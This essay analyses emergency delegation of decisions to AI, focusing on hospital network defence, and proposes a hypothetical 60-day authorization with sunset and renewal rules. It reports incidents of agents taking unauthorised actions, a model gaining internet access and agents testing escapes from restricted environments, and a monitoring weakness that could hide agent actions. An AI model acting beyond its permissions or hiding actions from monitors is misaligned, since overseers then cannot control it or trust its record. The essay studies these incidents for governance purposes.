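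Hospitals face less competitive pressure to delegate decisions to AI, because a hospital does not lose patients when another delegates more. Their rivals are attackers, and ordinary precautions still stop many of them. The NCSC says that tools like ARTEX mostly exploit leaked passwords and badly configured systems. It expects AI agents to become the best defence in time, but advises organisations to get basic security right first (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*). Rivalry matters more between AI developers and between states. The Trump administration opposes slowing AI development because it thinks China would then take the lead, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

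The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

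The 19 doctors were experienced, which makes the result more worrying, but the study does not prove that they lost skill. It was observational, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. In the later period they found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, also below the original rate. Lost skill could explain this only if it outweighed any help the AI gave within three months, so a change in workload or patients probably contributed. The study also did not test whether detection recovered once doctors stopped using AI.

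Replacing staff who have left would be harder than restoring skills that staff have lost. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo notes that US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government was cutting its expert workforce. He does not claim that AI caused the cuts. But an agency that has lost its experts has to recruit new ones before it can do the work without AI, which raises the cost of removing the system in the two-threshold model.

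The claim that machine decisions influence later ones has the least evidence. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that after a system is switched off, its scores and labels can stay in an organisation's records, where later staff or software treat them as facts. One of his examples is the Dutch tax authority, which used a self-learning program to flag childcare benefit claims for possible fraud. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and by 2021 it had compensated fewer than half of the recognised victims. The harm outlasted the program, but this does not show that later decisions relied on its scores. Frimpong's other example is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, and he acknowledges that he is inferring its lasting influence on recruiters.

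### Why delegation may end with the crisis

Many technologies adopted in emergencies were later dropped, including most contact-tracing apps and England's exam-grading formula. Software should be easier to give up than equipment, because a hospital can stop an AI system from acting by cancelling its passwords and access rights, while an army that abandons a drone needs another weapon.

Only someone who controls a program can easily stop it. ARTEX's developer withdrew the program on 8 October after reports of misuse, but copies kept circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 installations exposed to the internet, the FBI reported. A hospital would have more control over its own system, but would still need people who could do the system's work if it were stopped.

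Failures may also be harder to notice than a lowered exam grade. If an AI system disconnects healthy computers and no attack follows, staff may think the system prevented an attack.

### What happened after the incidents of 2026

A crisis caused by AI can tighten control over AI. Between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed about 30 cases in which agents had taken unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga. About half of the cases affected someone outside the companies.

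OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them got limited internet access through a configuration error. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the internet access to 20 September, so training resumed within 11 days of the incident.

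The pause led to stronger controls, but OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when to restart. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but as of 22 October the reviewers had not verified this.

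Governments have mostly asked for voluntary changes. In October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Britain said it would consider stronger legal protections and incident reporting. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plan gave regulators no new powers, set no timetable and placed no obligations on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The European Union had already postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act suits agents poorly because it relies on a system's risks staying fairly stable after release.

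Britain's October plan combined possible new controls on AI with wider use of AI in cyber defence. The same incidents can therefore lead to both restraints on developers and faster adoption of AI by defenders. Pressure on defenders has since grown. On 30 November, the FBI began a 90-day campaign on how to contain fast intrusions without interrupting essential services. Three days later, Eddy (2026) reported new CISA guidance in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

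### Published proposals for controlling delegation

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, bases his proposals on the law on government agencies, which, like AI systems, know more than the people who oversee them. He suggests delegating only for specific, limited purposes, keeping some decisions for people, and having people approve large changes. He also suggests requiring an AI system to give the real reasons for its decisions. He calls his analysis preliminary, and it concerns using AI to govern other AI, so it may not transfer fully to a hospital.

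In his later article, Caputo proposes keeping a file on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. He would also require a new official process whenever an update changes a model enough to amend the rule it applies.

Frimpong proposes a checklist for the period after a system is switched off. The organisation would preserve a record of the system's decisions, review what went wrong, repair the harm, let people challenge decisions and name someone responsible. He expects organisations to adopt it only if regulators or purchasing rules enforce it and the law protects staff who disclose problems.

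### A 60-day authorization for a hospital

The following hypothetical authorization lets an AI system isolate segments of a hospital network (parts that staff can disconnect separately) during attacks. It combines some of these proposals with the reversion rules for other emergency powers, and its numbers are invented.

| Part | Rule | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system may disconnect office and billing segments for up to one hour. It may not touch intensive care, operating theatres or medicine dispensing | Limited purposes and reserved decisions, from Caputo (2025) |
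| Logs | Network equipment records every action on a server that the system cannot alter | Records outside the agent's reach, from TechRadar |
| Updates | If the supplier changes the model materially, the system loses its powers until the hospital has tested it again | New process for changed models, from Caputo (2026) |
| Drills | Every week, one shift finds and contains a simulated intrusion with the system off | New here, to keep the fallback working |
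| Evaluator | An outsider judges the system by criteria set before day 1 and publishes the results by day 45 | Evaluation before renewal |
| Renewal | The regional health authority's ten-member board can add 30 days at a time, with six votes, then seven, then eight for every later renewal | Ackerman's rising majorities |
| Day 61 | Without a renewal, the system's credentials expire. It can still send alerts but cannot disconnect anything | A sunset clause, enforced through the short-lived credentials in TechRadar |

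The one-hour limit matches the time Roth says people may need to reach a decision. If a manager confirms the isolation within that time, it continues as a human decision. Otherwise the segment reconnects.

The scope depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that waiting an hour for a person adds 80 points of damage if an attack is real. Ignoring the cost of a correct isolation, the system should act without waiting only when:

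chance of a real attack > cost of a wrong isolation ÷ (80 + cost of a wrong isolation)

If wrongly isolating the billing office does 2 points of harm, the system should act when the chance of an attack is above 2.4%. If wrongly isolating intensive care does 160 points of harm, the chance has to be above 67%. Nobody can estimate these chances reliably for a new kind of attack, so a fixed list of segments the system may isolate is safer than letting it do this calculation.

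### Where the authorization could fail

Sixty days may produce too little evidence. If the system isolates 20 segments and is right every time, the upper limit on its true error rate is still almost 14% at the usual 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). Combining the results of fifteen hospitals with the same record could lower that limit to about 1%, if they used the same model and their errors were independent. An evaluator would therefore need to pool results from many hospitals or add simulated attacks.

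Attackers could exploit the rules by imitating an intrusion so that the system repeatedly disconnects the billing office. They could also wait out an isolation, since a segment reconnects after an hour if no manager answers. A low threshold for action makes this worse, because managers who see mostly false alarms may start confirming isolations without checking them. The hospital could require a second manager to review repeated isolations, but one may be hard to reach at night.

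The drills are likely to be the first thing a hospital drops, since an attack leaves little time for practice. The hospital could also cut its night security staff because the system seems to be working. The authorization could prevent this by requiring the hospital to fund those posts until two months after the system loses its powers. Staff would also need a baseline drill before day 1, so that later drills could show whether they had become slower.

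An attack might still be under way on day 61, and once renewal needs eight votes, three of the ten board members can end the system's powers. Ending them during an attack is acceptable only if staff can isolate segments themselves, which the drills should test. Isolations that managers have already confirmed would stay in force. But board members may renew the powers even after a poor evaluation, because those who vote against renewal could be blamed for the next attack. Officials who ended the airport shoe rule took the same risk.

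The hospital could also let the authorization lapse and ask for a new one on day 62, when the required majority would return to its original level. To prevent this, any new authorization for a similar system within a year should count as a renewal.

Some of the system's decisions would remain in use after its powers ended. If the system had labelled a nurse's account suspicious, another program might block the account months later. The hospital could apply Frimpong's idea of preserving a record of decisions by listing every label on day 61 and having a person check each one before other software used it.

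The hardest failure to prevent is nobody asking for the authorization. A supplier could add automatic isolation to security software a hospital already has, just as many hospitals already had Epic's deterioration index when COVID-19 arrived. The 60-day period would then never start unless purchasing contracts required the supplier to deliver the function switched off.
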